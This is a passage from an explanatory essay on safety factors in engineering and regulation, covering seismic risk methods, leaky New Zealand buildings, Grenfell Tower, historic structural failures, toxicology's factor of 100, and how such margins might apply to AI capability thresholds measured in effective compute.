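| 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 |

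At a scatter of 0.6, the same building has about a 0.7% chance of collapse in shaking half as strong, and about a 27% chance in shaking 1.5 times as strong. A fixed factor would be the same for a familiar frame and an experimental one. Under this rule, the designer of the experimental frame has to provide a larger ratio, but is allowed a smaller one if testing the frame reduces the scatter. The rule works only if the designer estimates the scatter honestly.

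Buildings designed to ordinary code rules are more likely to collapse in some places than in others, and an engineer who only multiplied by the published factors would not discover this. *Improving Performance of Buildings in Very High Seismic Regions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, reports that the calculated risk for typical designs is higher where the shaking is strongest, mainly because stronger shaking makes a building sway further and designers cannot increase its capacity to sway to match.

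### How FEMA P-58 simulates a building

In 2012 the Applied Technology Council, an engineering research organisation, finished ten years of work for FEMA on a fuller method called FEMA P-58. It estimates deaths, serious injuries, repair costs and repair time, because investors, insurers and lenders had told the project team that the standard performance levels did not help them make decisions. The calculation is a chain of probabilities:

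chance of a loss = sum of (chance of the shaking) × (chance of the building's movement, given the shaking) × (chance of the damage, given the movement) × (chance of the loss, given the damage)

The sum covers every combination of shaking, movement and damage. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a real building, so a computer estimates it from a sample of those combinations.

The engineer first lists what the building contains, from concrete walls to lifts and light fittings, and how many people are inside at different hours. FEMA P-58 supplies data on more than 700 groups of components. For each group, a fragility function gives the chance of a certain kind of damage at a given amount of movement. The engineer then uses a model of the structure to find how much each floor moves in an earthquake and how much that movement varies. This takes at least seven pairs of recorded ground motions,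 or 11 if the recordings are a poor match for the site.

Next the program simulates one possible outcome. If the chance of collapse at that level of shaking is 10%, the program draws a whole number from 1 to 100, and the building collapses if the number is 10 or less. A second draw picks the way it collapses, and a third picks the day and hour, which determine how many people are in the part that falls. If the building stands, the program draws the damage to its components. A concrete wall might have cracks that workers can fill with epoxy, damage that requires recasting part of the wall, or buckled reinforcement that requires replacing the wall.

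The last check is for a permanent lean. If a storey leans by 1% of its height, or 3 centimetres in 3 metres, the method assumes a 50% chance that the building is beyond repair. With the recommended scatter of 0.4, the chance is about 4% at half that lean and 96% at double. The computer repeats the whole calculation thousands of times and sorts the results from least to most severe, which gives the chance of exceeding any given loss. Engineers do this at eight levels of shaking to cover the range of earthquakes that might strike the site, and weight the results for each level by how often it is likely to occur.

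### Can engineers predict earthquake damage?

The FEMA P-58 method depends on decades of data. Seismologists have thousands of recordings of strong shaking, laboratories have broken walls, columns and joints under controlled loads, and engineers have surveyed damaged buildings after earthquakes. The developers adjusted the method in the second edition, completed in 2018, to agree better with damage in past earthquakes, according to the Applied Technology Council's *History of FEMA P-58*.

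Some inputs are still judgements. Hamburger and colleagues write that engineers have a limited ability to simulate collapse and must usually judge how a building would come down. FEMA had commissioned plans for much broader programmes of research and laboratory testing, but the programmes were never funded.

Paret, Freeman and Shuck (2017), three engineers who investigate damaged buildings, think the profession has far too much confidence in these methods. When they wrote *Performance-Based Design Procedures*, they knew of no building designed this way that had been through an earthquake as strong as its design assumed. They also cite contests in which experts predict the result of a laboratory test. In one held in 2010, 41 teams from 14 countries predicted how a single concrete bridge column would respond to six known ground motions. On average they predicted too little movement, and for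 most of the motions their average error on the column's permanent lean was more than 40%. A real building is much more complicated than a column, and its designer doesn't know which earthquake is coming.

In February 2011, an earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, produced stronger shaking than the national standard's estimate for an event expected about once in 2,475 years. Another strong earthquake had struck five months earlier, and both occurred on previously unknown faults.

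These objections matter less for a rule about probability than for a promise about one building. A designer does not need to predict the exact lean of a column if the scatter allows for the error. But a consistent bias is more dangerous. In the example with a scatter of 0.6, if the model overstates the median collapse level by 40%, the real chance of collapse is about 24% instead of 10%. If the median is right but the true scatter is 0.8, the chance is about 17%.

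Tall-building guidelines from Los Angeles and the Pacific Earthquake Engineering Research Center deal with this partly through peer review, in which independent specialists check the designer's assumptions and results. But specialists can disagree badly. Builders in Las Vegas stopped work on a 48-storey tower at the 26th floor after the financial crisis and the discovery of faulty reinforcement. Several teams of leading engineers then simulated how it would behave in an earthquake, using ASCE 41 or one of the tall-building guidelines. Paret and colleagues recount that the teams' predictions ranged from modest damage to total collapse. The teams worked for opposing parties, which may explain some of the disagreement, but each could defend its model under the published rules.

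Experience in Christchurch was more encouraging. Uma, Dhakal and MacRae (2013) judge in *Implementation of Low Damage Construction* that most buildings protected life as the code intended, with a few exceptions. One was the CTV office building, where 115 of the 185 victims of the February earthquake died. The code's objectives covered health and safety but not the cost of repairs, so a building could comply and still be expensive to repair. The earthquakes led engineers to ask whether those objectives were enough.

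### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's code came into force in January 1993. Soon afterwards, Mediterranean-style houses became fashionable, with flat plaster-like walls, balconies and no eaves to keep off the rain. New Zealand is wetter than the Mediterranean, and its heavy rain often comes with wind that drives water into cracks. Many of the houses had no drainage gap behind the cladding, so water that got in could not get out.

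Untreated timber made the damage worse. New Zealand dropped its requirement for boron treatment in 1996, after a timber company produced research suggesting that kiln-dried wood did not need it. The journalist Simon Collins quotes Phil O'Sullivan of Prendos, a building survey company, warning that walls without boron can rot through within six months of water getting in. The later rules required four times as much boron as the old minimum.

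In 2002 the Building Industry Authority, the national regulator, appointed Hunn, Bond and Kernohan to investigate. Their *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (2002) put the cost of repairing a decade of badly clad apartments at NZ$120 million to NZ$240 million, which some people told them was exaggerated. In 2009 the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes of all kinds had the problem. Their central estimate was 42,000 homes, at a total cost of NZ$11.3 billion, or about NZ$270,000 per home.

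That figure is the cost of the leaks, not of the change in the law. As Layton points out, some homes would have leaked under the old rules too, and the new rules may have brought savings elsewhere. He does not rule out that the reform was worthwhile overall. Just converting the figure from 2008 to 1991 prices halves it to NZ$5.6 billion.

The investigators found weaknesses at almost every stage of approval. The Verification Method for keeping rain out of houses was nine lines long and mostly referred the reader to a test standard. The rules for structural strength were much more detailed, and inspectors concentrated on what they could check. For cladding, inspectors relied on appraisals, many from BRANZ, the building industry's research association. BRANZ had appraised about 26 cladding systems, but Hunn and colleagues knew of no specific water-penetration tests supporting those appraisals.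 Under a stricter official scheme, the regulator had accredited only 11 products, none of them cladding.

Councils accepted the appraisals with few questions because they lacked the staff to investigate. Some councils judged their staff by how quickly they issued permits. The law required no inspection during construction, so a council might never look at a wall before the cladding covered it.

The commission that designed the system in the 1980s wanted a compulsory guarantee for new houses and a rule on waterproofing to prevent materials from deteriorating. Parliament enacted neither, according to extracts from the investigators' final findings published by the journalist Andrew Laxon. Developers could liquidate their companies once a building was finished, leaving the owner with only the council to sue.

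Many people blamed the performance-based approach, and *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) reports that the episode has a reputation as a textbook case of how not to use that approach. Hunn and colleagues accepted that the new code had allowed the risky style to spread so fast, but did not think there was enough evidence to blame the approach. Almost no one in the industry wanted to return to the old rules.

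Canada's experience supports them. More than half of about 800 apartment complexes built in Vancouver between 1980 and 1995 also leaked, although Canada's building code was then largely prescriptive. The change to untreated timber was a mistake in a detailed material rule, and a prescriptive system could have made the same mistake.

### Grenfell Tower

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* explains that in England the Building Act 1984 allows ministers to make building regulations and, separately, to approve practical guidance on meeting them. The regulations required external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire", taking account of the building's height, use and position, but did not define "adequately". Most designers used the guidance, Approved Document B, which accepted wall surfaces rated Class 0. The rating was based on small tests of a panel's surface, and an aluminium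 panel could pass even if its plastic core burned fiercely.

A refurbishment that ended in 2016 clad Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, in panels with a polyethylene core. On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire spread to the cladding and up the building, and 72 people died. In the UK government's response to the inquiry, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report* (2025), the deputy prime minister apologised for the state's failure to keep the residents safe.

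The inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, blamed government and industry. A large test done for the government in 2001 had shown that panels of this type burned violently, but officials kept the results confidential and did not tighten the guidance. The inquiry found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the cladding panels and insulation, including manipulated tests and misleading claims. Each firm working on the refurbishment assumed someone else was responsible for the walls' fire safety, and the local council's inspectors failed to check the design properly.

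Vague wording in the regulations contributed, but Class 0 was a precise criterion that measured the wrong thing. Anyone who treated it as a safe route was relying on a prescriptive rule. Unlike New Zealand's Acceptable Solutions, the English guidance did not guarantee compliance with the law. The inquiry recommended a clear warning about this in each section of the guidance, and the government accepted the recommendation in full.

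Judith Hackitt, an engineer, reviewed the building regulations for the government after the fire. In her 2018 report, she blamed ignorance, indifference, unclear responsibilities and weak enforcement, but still recommended rules based on outcomes. Ministers took a more prescriptive approach and, from December 2018, banned combustible materials in the external walls of new blocks of flats more than 18 metres high. A ban is cruder than a performance test, but an inspector can enforce it without judging a fire engineer's calculations.

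Replacing the guidance has taken longer. The UK government's *Implementation timeline for Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommendations* set a 2026 date for recommendations for a new Approved Document B. The government's *Progress report May 2026* moved them to 2027, ten years after the fire.

### Which faults belong to the approach

Dishonest testing, poor workmanship and overworked inspectors would weaken any code, but a performance-based code is more vulnerable because it relies more on the people who carry out and check the demonstration. An inspector can check a boiler plate's thickness with a ruler and a table, but has to know how water moves through a wall to judge a new cladding system, or trust somebody who does.

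The approach also allows designers to drop precautions whose purpose they have forgotten. Traditional New Zealand houses had eaves and a second barrier behind the outer wall, which coped with leaks even where nobody had planned for them. Hunn and colleagues noticed that large housing companies using standard, well-tried designs generally avoided the problem. A prescriptive rule can preserve such precautions even if nobody can explain them.

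Slow feedback made both failures worse. Rot can spread for years inside a wall, and flammable cladding looks harmless until there is a fire. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* points to weak information sharing among New Zealand's local authorities, which each applied the code separately. The chairman of the national regulator later apologised for not telling the responsible minister about the leaks sooner, according to the New Zealand Government's *Government strengthens BIA, welcomes Hunn report*.

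Responsibility is harder to assign when the law leaves the means open. The political scientist Peter May, who studied the leaky buildings in 2003, later found gaps in accountability in building and fire safety, food safety and nuclear power. His paper *Regulatory regimes and accountability* (2007) warned that these gaps could let industry gain too much influence over its regulators. A New Zealand government review in 2009 found that many designers thought the builder was responsible for meeting the code, while many builders thought the council was.

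New Zealand replaced its building law in 2004 but kept the performance-based approach, with more cautious rules and compulsory accreditation for the councils that issue permits. Private certifiers could also apply, but none had qualified when Layton wrote. The reforms have not ended the leaks. BRANZ (2020) reported that several recent studies had found them in houses less than ten years old, and that people in the industry thought some of its practices still encouraged poor building.

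## What a safety factor does not protect against

A safety factor compares one strength with one load, so it protects well against mistakes about the size of either, but it may do nothing against a kind of failure that the designer never considered. New Zealand's leaky houses rotted and Grenfell Tower burned, and doubling the safety factor on every beam would have prevented neither disaster. A law that relied on a margin alone would have the same weakness, whether it covered bridges or AI models.

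### Five things that can go wrong

A larger safety factor helps more with some of the five problems Hansson lists than with others. Suppose a designer expects a rod to carry 2 tonnes and can choose one that breaks at 4 tonnes or one that breaks at 8.

| Problem | Example | Factor of 2 | Factor of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher load | The load is really 5 tonnes | Breaks | Holds |
| Worse material | The steel is 60% weaker than expected | Breaks | Holds |
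| Imperfect theory | The real stress is 2.5 times the calculated stress | Breaks | Holds |
| Unknown mechanism | Cold makes the steel brittle | Unclear | Unclear |
| Human error | The designer forgets 3 tonnes of the load | Breaks | Holds |
| Human error | Nobody tightens the bolt that holds the rod | Falls | Falls |

The larger factor helps whenever the mistake is a wrong number in the original calculation. It does not help with the loose bolt, because a stronger rod does not keep the bolt from coming undone. Errors of theory can be of either kind. A designer may consider the right stress but miscalculate it, or may leave out something that matters, such as temperature or the number of times the load is applied and removed.

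Designers can set a separate factor only for a failure mechanism they know about. Extra strength helps against unknown mechanisms that depend on stress, but nobody can say in advance how much would be enough.

### The Quebec Bridge

An underestimate of weight contributed to one of the worst bridge disasters in history. In the early 1900s, the Phoenix Bridge Company was building a railway bridge over the St Lawrence River near Quebec. Its consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, had lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet, which would have made it the longest in the world, but the designers did not properly update their estimate of the bridge's weight. The steel weighed about 73 million pounds, 18% more than the estimated 62 million.

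Cooper had also approved unusually high stresses, up to 24,000 psi under extreme loads. He learned of the extra weight in 1906, after workers had put up part of the bridge. He judged that it would raise the stresses by 7 to 10%, and he let the work continue. On 29 August 1907 the unfinished southern half collapsed and killed 75 workers.

A larger safety factor protects well against an underestimated weight. If a bridge carried only its own weight, an extra 18% would reduce a factor of 1.67 to 1.42 and a factor of 2 to 1.69. The royal commission that investigated the collapse considered the weight error alone serious enough to condemn the bridge.

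The collapse began, however, with a part whose behaviour engineers understood poorly. The bridge's lower edge near the pier consisted of huge steel members in compression, each made of four upright ribs joined by a lattice of lighter bars. The ribs could carry the load only if the lattice made them bend as one piece, and the lattice was too weak to do so. For comparison, a stack of four planks is 16 times as stiff when the planks are glued together as when they can slide over one another. The commission concluded that engineers did not yet know enough about such large columns to design them economically.

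More steel would probably have helped, since lowering the stress in the ribs also puts less strain on the lattice. The replacement bridge had much heavier members, but in 1916 a casting that supported its central span broke as workers lifted the span into place. The span fell into the river and 13 people died. The extra strength designed into the finished bridge did not protect against a failure of the lifting equipment.

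### Strong ships that broke in the cold

On 16 January 1943, the new tanker *Schenectady* broke in two at its dock in Portland, Oregon, in still water and air at about −3°C. TWI's *Schenectady T2 tanker* gives the calculated stress in the deck as 68 newtons per square millimetre. Ordinary ship steel of the time had a tensile strength of roughly 400 newtons per square millimetre, so the deck had a safety factor of about 6 against breaking in tension.

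The *Schenectady* was one of thousands of ships that American yards welded together during the war, most of them Liberty cargo ships. A Board of Investigation examined the records of 4,694 welded merchant ships and found that 970 had suffered fractures, most of them minor. *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality* (Cushing, 2016) reprints the board's conclusions and reports that 25 ships fractured right across the main deck or the bottom. Eight of the 25 sank, and structural failures killed 26 people in all. Yet the board judged the overall strength of the ships satisfactory and the usual method of calculating hull stress valid.

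The cause was brittle fracture, which started at notches in the cold steel. Metallurgists measure how prone a steel is to brittle fracture by cutting a notch in a small bar, breaking it with a swinging pendulum and recording how much energy the bar absorbs. A more brittle steel absorbs less energy. The version of this test used for the ships is called the Charpy test.

*Investigation of Fractured Steel Plates Removed from Welded Ships* (Williams and Ellinger, 1949) reports National Bureau of Standards tests on plates from 48 damaged ships. Most of the plates met the strength and chemical composition specifications under which the yards had bought them. But every plate tested in which a fracture had started had to be at least 21°C to absorb 15 foot-pounds, the report's dividing line between brittle and tough. Most of the ships had broken between −1°C and 4°C, and none was known to have broken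 above 13°C.

Plates where cracks ended were tougher than plates where cracks began. Among plates less than three quarters of an inch thick, the first group absorbed an average of 12.2 foot-pounds at the temperature of the accident, and the second absorbed 5.9. The two groups' results overlapped, as expected, since nobody knew the exact forces on each plate. An earlier report from the Bureau had called ordinary tension tests "wholly inadequate" for choosing ship steel because they did not reveal this weakness.

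A simple formula from fracture mechanics, a theory that engineers developed largely after the war, shows why a factor on tensile strength was a poor guide. In a wide plate, a crack starts to run when the stress reaches about

σ = *K*/√(π*a*)

where *K* is the toughness of the steel and *a* is half the length of the crack. Tensile strength does not appear in the formula. Suppose that cooling reduces the toughness of a plate from 100 to 25, in the usual units of megapascals times the square root of a metre.

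| Plate | Stress | Longest crack it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 68 N/mm² | 138 cm |
| Cold | 68 N/mm² | 9 cm |
| Cold, with twice the safety factor | 34 N/mm² | 34 cm |

Doubling the safety factor lets the cold plate tolerate a longer crack, but one still much shorter than the warm plate can tolerate, and it takes twice as much steel. The cracks also began at hatch corners, ladder openings and faulty welds, where the stress was well above average, so the tolerable crack length there would have been much shorter. Williams and Ellinger suspected that a plate's thickness affected how sensitive the steel was to notches, so thicker plates might not have delivered the full benefit.

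The remedies had little to do with the safety factor. Shipyards rounded off sharp corners and improved their welding. They also cut slots along the decks and covered them with riveted straps, so that a crack would stop at the slot, and these crack arrestors worked well. In riveted ships, the edge of every plate could stop a crack in the same way, which may be why steel that had served well in them failed in welded ships.

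Engineers also began to use toughness as a criterion. By the early 1950s, according to TWI, they treated the temperature at which a steel absorbed 15 foot-pounds as the highest at which a brittle fracture would start. Later research showed that this threshold was too low for steels with different alloys and heat treatments.

### The Comet's pressure tests

The de Havilland company gave the Comet, the first jet airliner, a larger safety factor than the law required, and the extra strength contributed to a false sense of security. The Comet flew at about twice the height of other airliners, so its cabin had to hold air at 8.25 psi above the pressure of the thin air outside. British rules required the cabin to withstand 1⅓ times this pressure difference without permanent stretching and twice the difference without breaking. De Havilland designed the cabin for 2½ times the difference and tested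 it to twice.

The company had two reasons, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). It wanted a larger margin against losing a window or door. It also believed that a cabin that survived a test at double pressure would not fail from fatigue. The Air Registration Board, which advised on aircraft safety, and other experts shared that belief.

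By 1952 engineers had begun to doubt it. The Air Registration Board proposed a test of 15,000 repeated loadings in June 1953, and de Havilland started its own test the next month on a section of cabin it had already used for pressure tests. The section lasted 18,000 cycles before a crack spread from a small defect at the corner of a window. No Comet had yet made more than about 800 pressurised flights, so the reserve seemed ample.

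On 10 January 1954, Comet G-ALYP broke up near the Italian island of Elba after about 1,290 flights, killing all 35 people on board. Its owner stopped flying Comets while engineers looked for possible causes and modified the aircraft. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* records that they did not consider fatigue of the cabin. Flights resumed on 23 March, and a second Comet was lost near Naples on 8 April. The court of inquiry attributed the Elba accident to fatigue of the pressure cabin, but Hansard (1955) records that it could give no positive answer for Naples, where nobody could recover the wreckage.

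The test section had lasted about 14 times as long as the aircraft lost off Elba, partly because of the earlier strength test. That test used double the normal cabin pressure, which permanently stretched the metal at the corners of the windows. When the pressure fell, the surrounding metal squeezed the stretched part, which slowed the growth of cracks. The Comets in service had never been pressurized that highly, so the fatigue test overstated how long they would last.

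Government engineers then put a complete Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure. According to the Press Association's *Comet Inquiry*, the cabin failed after the equivalent of 9,000 flying hours, while the Naples aircraft had flown about 2,700. If fatigue did cause that accident, the test cabin lasted more than three times as long as another of the same design. The result of a single fatigue test, even on a whole aircraft, needs a large allowance for this variation.

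Extra metal can help against fatigue. The Farnborough engineers found stresses near one window corner of about 70% of the metal's breaking strength, so the local factor was only about 1.4, not 2½. In many metal parts, fatigue life falls with roughly the fifth power of stress, so cutting the stress by a fifth would make the part last about three times as long. But de Havilland had no basis for choosing how much metal to add, because its proof test showed only that the cabin could hold the pressure once, and an airliner has to hold it on thousands of flights.

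### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

Fatigue and brittle fracture both depend on stress, so a high enough factor would have reduced the danger in the ships and the Comet. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State had a different weakness. It opened in July 1940 with a main span of 2,800 feet, a deck only 39 feet wide and solid side girders 8 feet deep. It collapsed that November in a wind of about 42 miles per hour.

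The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in a wind of about 42 miles per hour, which exerts a steady pressure of about 4.5 pounds per square foot. A wind of 84 miles per hour would push four times as hard, and the bridge could have withstood that. Othmar Ammann, Theodore von Kármán and Glenn Woodruff, who investigated for the federal government, found that it was strong enough for all the steady forces that designers normally considered. It failed because it was very flexible and the wind made it oscillate.

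As the deck twisted, it changed the flow of air around itself, and the changed flow pushed it further. An oscillation grows if the wind adds more energy in each cycle than friction in the structure removes. Suppose each twist is 5% larger than the last. The movement doubles in about 14 cycles, or roughly a minute at the rate the bridge was twisting. A deck that could survive twice as much movement would therefore gain only a minute. (The real oscillation levelled off, and the bridge twisted for about an hour before most of the main span fell.)

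The replacement Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened in 1950 with a wider deck and open trusses 33 feet deep. Engineers changed its stiffness and shape to keep oscillations from growing, and tested models of it in a wind tunnel. A designer who wanted only more strength might also have chosen a deeper truss, but could equally have kept the solid girders and thickened their plates.

### A separate check for each failure mode

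By the 1960s, pressure-vessel engineers knew of many failure modes and had a different defence against almost every one. ASME described these failure modes and defences in 1969, when it explained the rules that let manufacturers use a lower safety factor if they analysed their designs more closely.

| Failure mode | Main protection |
|---|---|
| Too much elastic movement, including buckling | Special limits that depend on shape and stiffness |
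| Too much permanent stretching | Limits on the stress from pressure and other loads |
| Brittle fracture | Choice of material |
| Slow stretching or rupture of hot metal (creep) | No use at temperatures where creep matters |
| A little more permanent stretching in each cycle | A limit on combined primary and secondary stress |
| Fatigue | A limit on peak stress for the expected number of cycles |
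| Cracking from stress and corrosion | Left to the designer |
| Fatigue made worse by corrosion | Left to the designer |

Only some of the protections in these codes are safety factors. A vessel could meet every stress limit and still be dangerous if its steel turned brittle in winter, so the rules addressed brittle fracture through the choice of steel. They had no general solution for corrosion.

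Where ASME did use a factor, its size could be misleading. ASME warned that its fatigue factor of 20 on the number of cycles did not mean a vessel would last 20 times its specified life. The tests used small polished samples, so the factor had to cover scatter in the results and the effects of size and environment. In tests on model and full-size vessels, no crack went through a wall in less than three times the permitted number of cycles. Much of the factor of 20 therefore made up for differences between a laboratory sample and a vessel.

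The list gives a fair idea of what a mature code needs besides a safety factor, but it was based partly on past disasters. ASME could include brittle fracture and fatigue because ships and aircraft had already failed in those ways.

### Building on unknown ground

Foundation engineers know much less about their material than boiler makers do. Mills make steel to a specification, but foundation engineers work with the soil already at the site, and a few boreholes sample only a small part of it. They commonly use a safety factor of about 3 against soil failure beneath a footing, compared with 1.67 for a steel beam. If the clay has half its expected strength, the actual factor is 1.5, and the soil can still support the building.

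The same building could sink 30 centimetres without the soil giving way, because a steady load slowly squeezes water out of clay. Engineers therefore have to calculate settlement separately. A factor of 3 also doesn't help much if the boreholes have missed a cavity.

In a 1969 lecture, the American engineer Ralph Peck described an alternative to designing everything for the worst ground that might exist. His observational method has several steps:

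1. Explore the site well enough to learn the general nature of the ground.
2. Work out the most likely conditions and the worst ones that the evidence allows.
3. Design for the most likely conditions.
4. Choose what to measure during construction, and calculate what the measurements should be in both the likely and the worst conditions.
5. Decide in advance what to do about every important departure from the design that anyone can foresee.
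6. Measure, compare and change the design if necessary.

Suppose contractors are digging a deep pit and holding its walls apart with steel struts. The engineer expects a load of 60 tonnes on each strut but cannot rule out 110. Struts that fail at 100 tonnes have a safety factor of 1.67 at the expected load but would fail in the worst case. Under Peck's method, the engineer could still use them, measure the load in every strut and keep spares on site. If any load reached 75 tonnes, the contractors would stop digging and add a strut. Peck described a Chicago excavation where engineers did much the same and needed only a few of the spare struts.

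The method depends on having time to respond. If the load rises by 5 tonnes a day, the contractors have five days between the warning at 75 tonnes and failure at 100. If it rises by 20 tonnes a day, they have 30 hours, which is too short if fitting a spare takes two days. Peck also required a design that could still be changed. The method would not have saved the *Schenectady*, which broke without any useful warning.

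In August 1907 inspectors at Quebec noticed that some of the bridge's compression members were bending, but nobody had agreed what to do about such a warning. One bend grew from about three quarters of an inch to about two inches in little more than a week. The engineers argued over whether that member had been bent before installation, and an inspector travelled to New York to consult Cooper. On 29 August Cooper telegraphed the bridge company's office in Pennsylvania to put no more load on the bridge. It fell that afternoon, before anyone had passed the order on to the site. A rule agreed beforehand, such as clearing the bridge if any member bent by an inch, would have given the workers days to leave.

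### Factors or probabilities

Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether safety factors are a permanent necessity or a substitute for better data. Some reliability theorists take the second view. Hansson quotes T. L. Zhu, who wrote in 1993 that reliability-based design was much more reasonable in theory and that safety factors would dominate only "for a period", while engineers lacked statistics on loads and materials. Thirty years earlier, Freudenthal had wanted to replace the safety factor with a probability of failure.

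Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, argue that engineers need both. Probabilities help engineers set priorities and judge how much a safety measure achieves. But in most applications, too much is uncertain to calculate an objective probability of failure. They consider safety factors indispensable against dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability, such as a new kind of bridge failing in some new way.

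A reliability theorist could answer that engineers can estimate the risk from what they don't know. For a beam with a calculated failure chance of 1 in 84,000, the designer might guess that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation omits a failure mode, and a 1 in 10 chance that the beam would fail if it does. Together these guesses add a risk of 1 in 10,000, about eight times the calculated one. Even though they are guesses, they show that the missing mode is the greater danger, which is a reason to spend money looking for it before making the beam stronger.

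The example also counts against relying on safety factors. Doubling the beam's strength would almost eliminate the calculated risk, but it would reduce the larger risk from the unknown failure mode only if that mode depended on strength. The Tacoma and Quebec disasters suggest that engineers cannot count on that. A safety factor will not necessarily cover what the calculation left out, even though Doorn and Hansson are right that a calculated probability cannot settle the matter.

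Hansson's case for independent barriers is stronger. He imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship and a calculation that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved. He thinks a good engineer should install the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong. The *Titanic* had 16 watertight compartments and could float with four of them flooded, but it carried lifeboats for only about half the people on board. Lifeboats can save people whatever made the ship sink, much as the riveted straps on the wartime ships could stop a crack wherever it started.

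Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, offer a more modest defence of safety factors as rules for people who have to decide before they have all the facts. They compare them to the advice to stay three seconds behind the car in front. A driver cannot calculate the best distance from everyone's reaction times and brakes, and would drive worse if they tried, but three seconds is easy to use and safe enough. In their view, a factor is a method for making decisions, not a definition of what makes a decision right, and any claim that a design is "sufficiently safe" because it meets the factor is provisional.

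Clausen and Cantwell also show how such a rule can lead to a conclusion that the data do not support. In an invented example, a dose of 4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight does rats no visible harm, and dividing by 10 for the difference between species gives 0.4 as a safe dose for people. But the rat result has considerable statistical uncertainty, and people may be anywhere from about a fifth as sensitive as rats to 13 times as sensitive. The highest harmless dose for people could therefore be anywhere from about 0.15 to 33 milligrams per kilogram, so less than half the supposedly safe dose might still cause harm.

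A regulator may still have to use the rule, because refusing to choose a number could leave people exposed to any dose. Clausen and Cantwell add that a factor in long use may reflect useful experience, since officials adjusted it after accidents and new research, even if nobody recorded why. This defence applies better to the older boiler factors than to a number chosen for a new technology.

### Toxicology's factor of 100

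Toxicologists use a safety factor of 100 for food additives, which they can apply without knowing how an additive causes harm. This factor developed separately from the engineers' factors. Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson (2006), in *Generalizing the safety factor approach*, found no sign that the two disciplines had ever communicated about safety factors.

*Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) describes the original factor of 100 as arbitrary, as did an international committee when it adopted the figure in 1957. At first the factor was also meant to cover the combined effects of several chemicals, but regulators later dropped that purpose. They now usually explain 100 as 10 for the difference between animals and people, multiplied by 10 for differences among people.

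The factor of 100 for food additives combines a ten for differences between animals and people with a ten for differences among people, and neither ten is a worst case. For 37% of the 61 cancer drugs in one comparison, the dose that killed a tenth of the mice was more than ten times the highest dose patients could tolerate. For rats the share was 19%. These shares may be different for food additives, because cancer patients are often frail and the studies were short-term tests of unusually toxic drugs. A substance can also exceed the ten for species differences and stay within the full factor of 100 if people differ little in their sensitivity to it.

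The starting dose is also uncertain. An animal study may find no visible effect because it used too few animals, and Martin and colleagues cite cases in which a supposedly harmless dose could have affected up to 25% of the animals. Regulators generally aim for a risk of no more than 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, which is far too small to observe in such a study. Martin and colleagues conclude that nobody can say whether the factor of 100 achieves this. For some substances, toxicologists have measured how animals and people absorb and break down the chemical. They can replace parts of the default factor with those measurements, which may make it smaller or larger than 100.

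## The units, sizes and evidence of AI capability margins

Toxicologists can divide a dose by 100 because zero milligrams means no dose. To divide a model's ability in the same way, an AI regulator would need a scale on which zero means no ability, and ordinary test scores do not provide one. Anthropic and Google avoided this problem by stating their first margins as a factor of 6 in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Anthropic dropped its figure in 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support one.

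### Why a factor needs a true zero

A safety factor of 5 is the same in tonnes and newtons because load has a true zero. Celsius and Fahrenheit put their zeros at arbitrary points, so a room at 20°C is not twice as hot as one at 10°C. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, and their ratio is 1.36 instead of 2.

The zero of a percentage score depends on which tasks are in the test, so it is not a true zero, even though a model can fail every task. Suppose model A solves 20 of 100 tasks and model B solves 80, four times as many. If the testers add 100 easy tasks that both models can solve, A scores 60% and B scores 90%, and the ratio drops to 1.5, although neither model has changed. The gap also shrinks, from 60 percentage points to 30, so a margin in points depends on the choice of tasks as well.

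A percentage point can also mean different things at different places on the scale. Statisticians often convert percentages to odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When better tools raised Opus 4.5 from 42% to 78% on CORE-Bench, its odds rose from 0.72 to 3.5, a factor of 4.9. The same factor would raise a model from 10% to 35%, or from 80% to 95%. The same elicitation gap could therefore amount to 36, 25 or 15 points, depending on the model's starting score. Real gains are less regular than this, as the other Claude models' results on CORE-Bench showed.

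A law could still set a margin in points for one named test with a fixed set of tasks, much as the American steamboat act of 1852 rated boilers against one standard boiler. The number would have no meaning for any other test.

The table applies a factor of 4 to several possible units, using invented thresholds.

| Unit | Threshold | Highest value under a factor of 4 | Does zero mean none? |
|---|---|---|---|
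| Score on a test with four answers per question | 80% | 20%, which is worse than guessing | No |
| Training compute, adjusted for better methods | 100 times today's model | 25 times today's model | Yes |
| Length of task the model can complete | 8 hours | 2 hours | Yes |
| Date when models reach the threshold | January 2028 | None, because nobody can divide a date by 4 | No |
| Extra success for a human user | 20 points | 5 points | Yes, compared with a chosen baseline |

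Risk also has a true zero, so ratios between risk levels are meaningful. *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policies with government guidance by the think tank IAPS, suggests setting one risk threshold 100 times lower than the next.

### Effective compute

Training compute has a true zero, an untrained model, so ratios of compute are meaningful. But raw compute is a poor guide to ability, because better methods can produce a more capable model from the same compute. Developers therefore adjust for better methods and call the result effective compute. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* defines an increase of *K* in effective compute as an improvement on relevant tasks equal to what the baseline model would gain from *K* times as much training compute. If a new method makes a model perform as well as the old method would with six times the compute,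 effective compute has risen sixfold, even if raw compute is unchanged.

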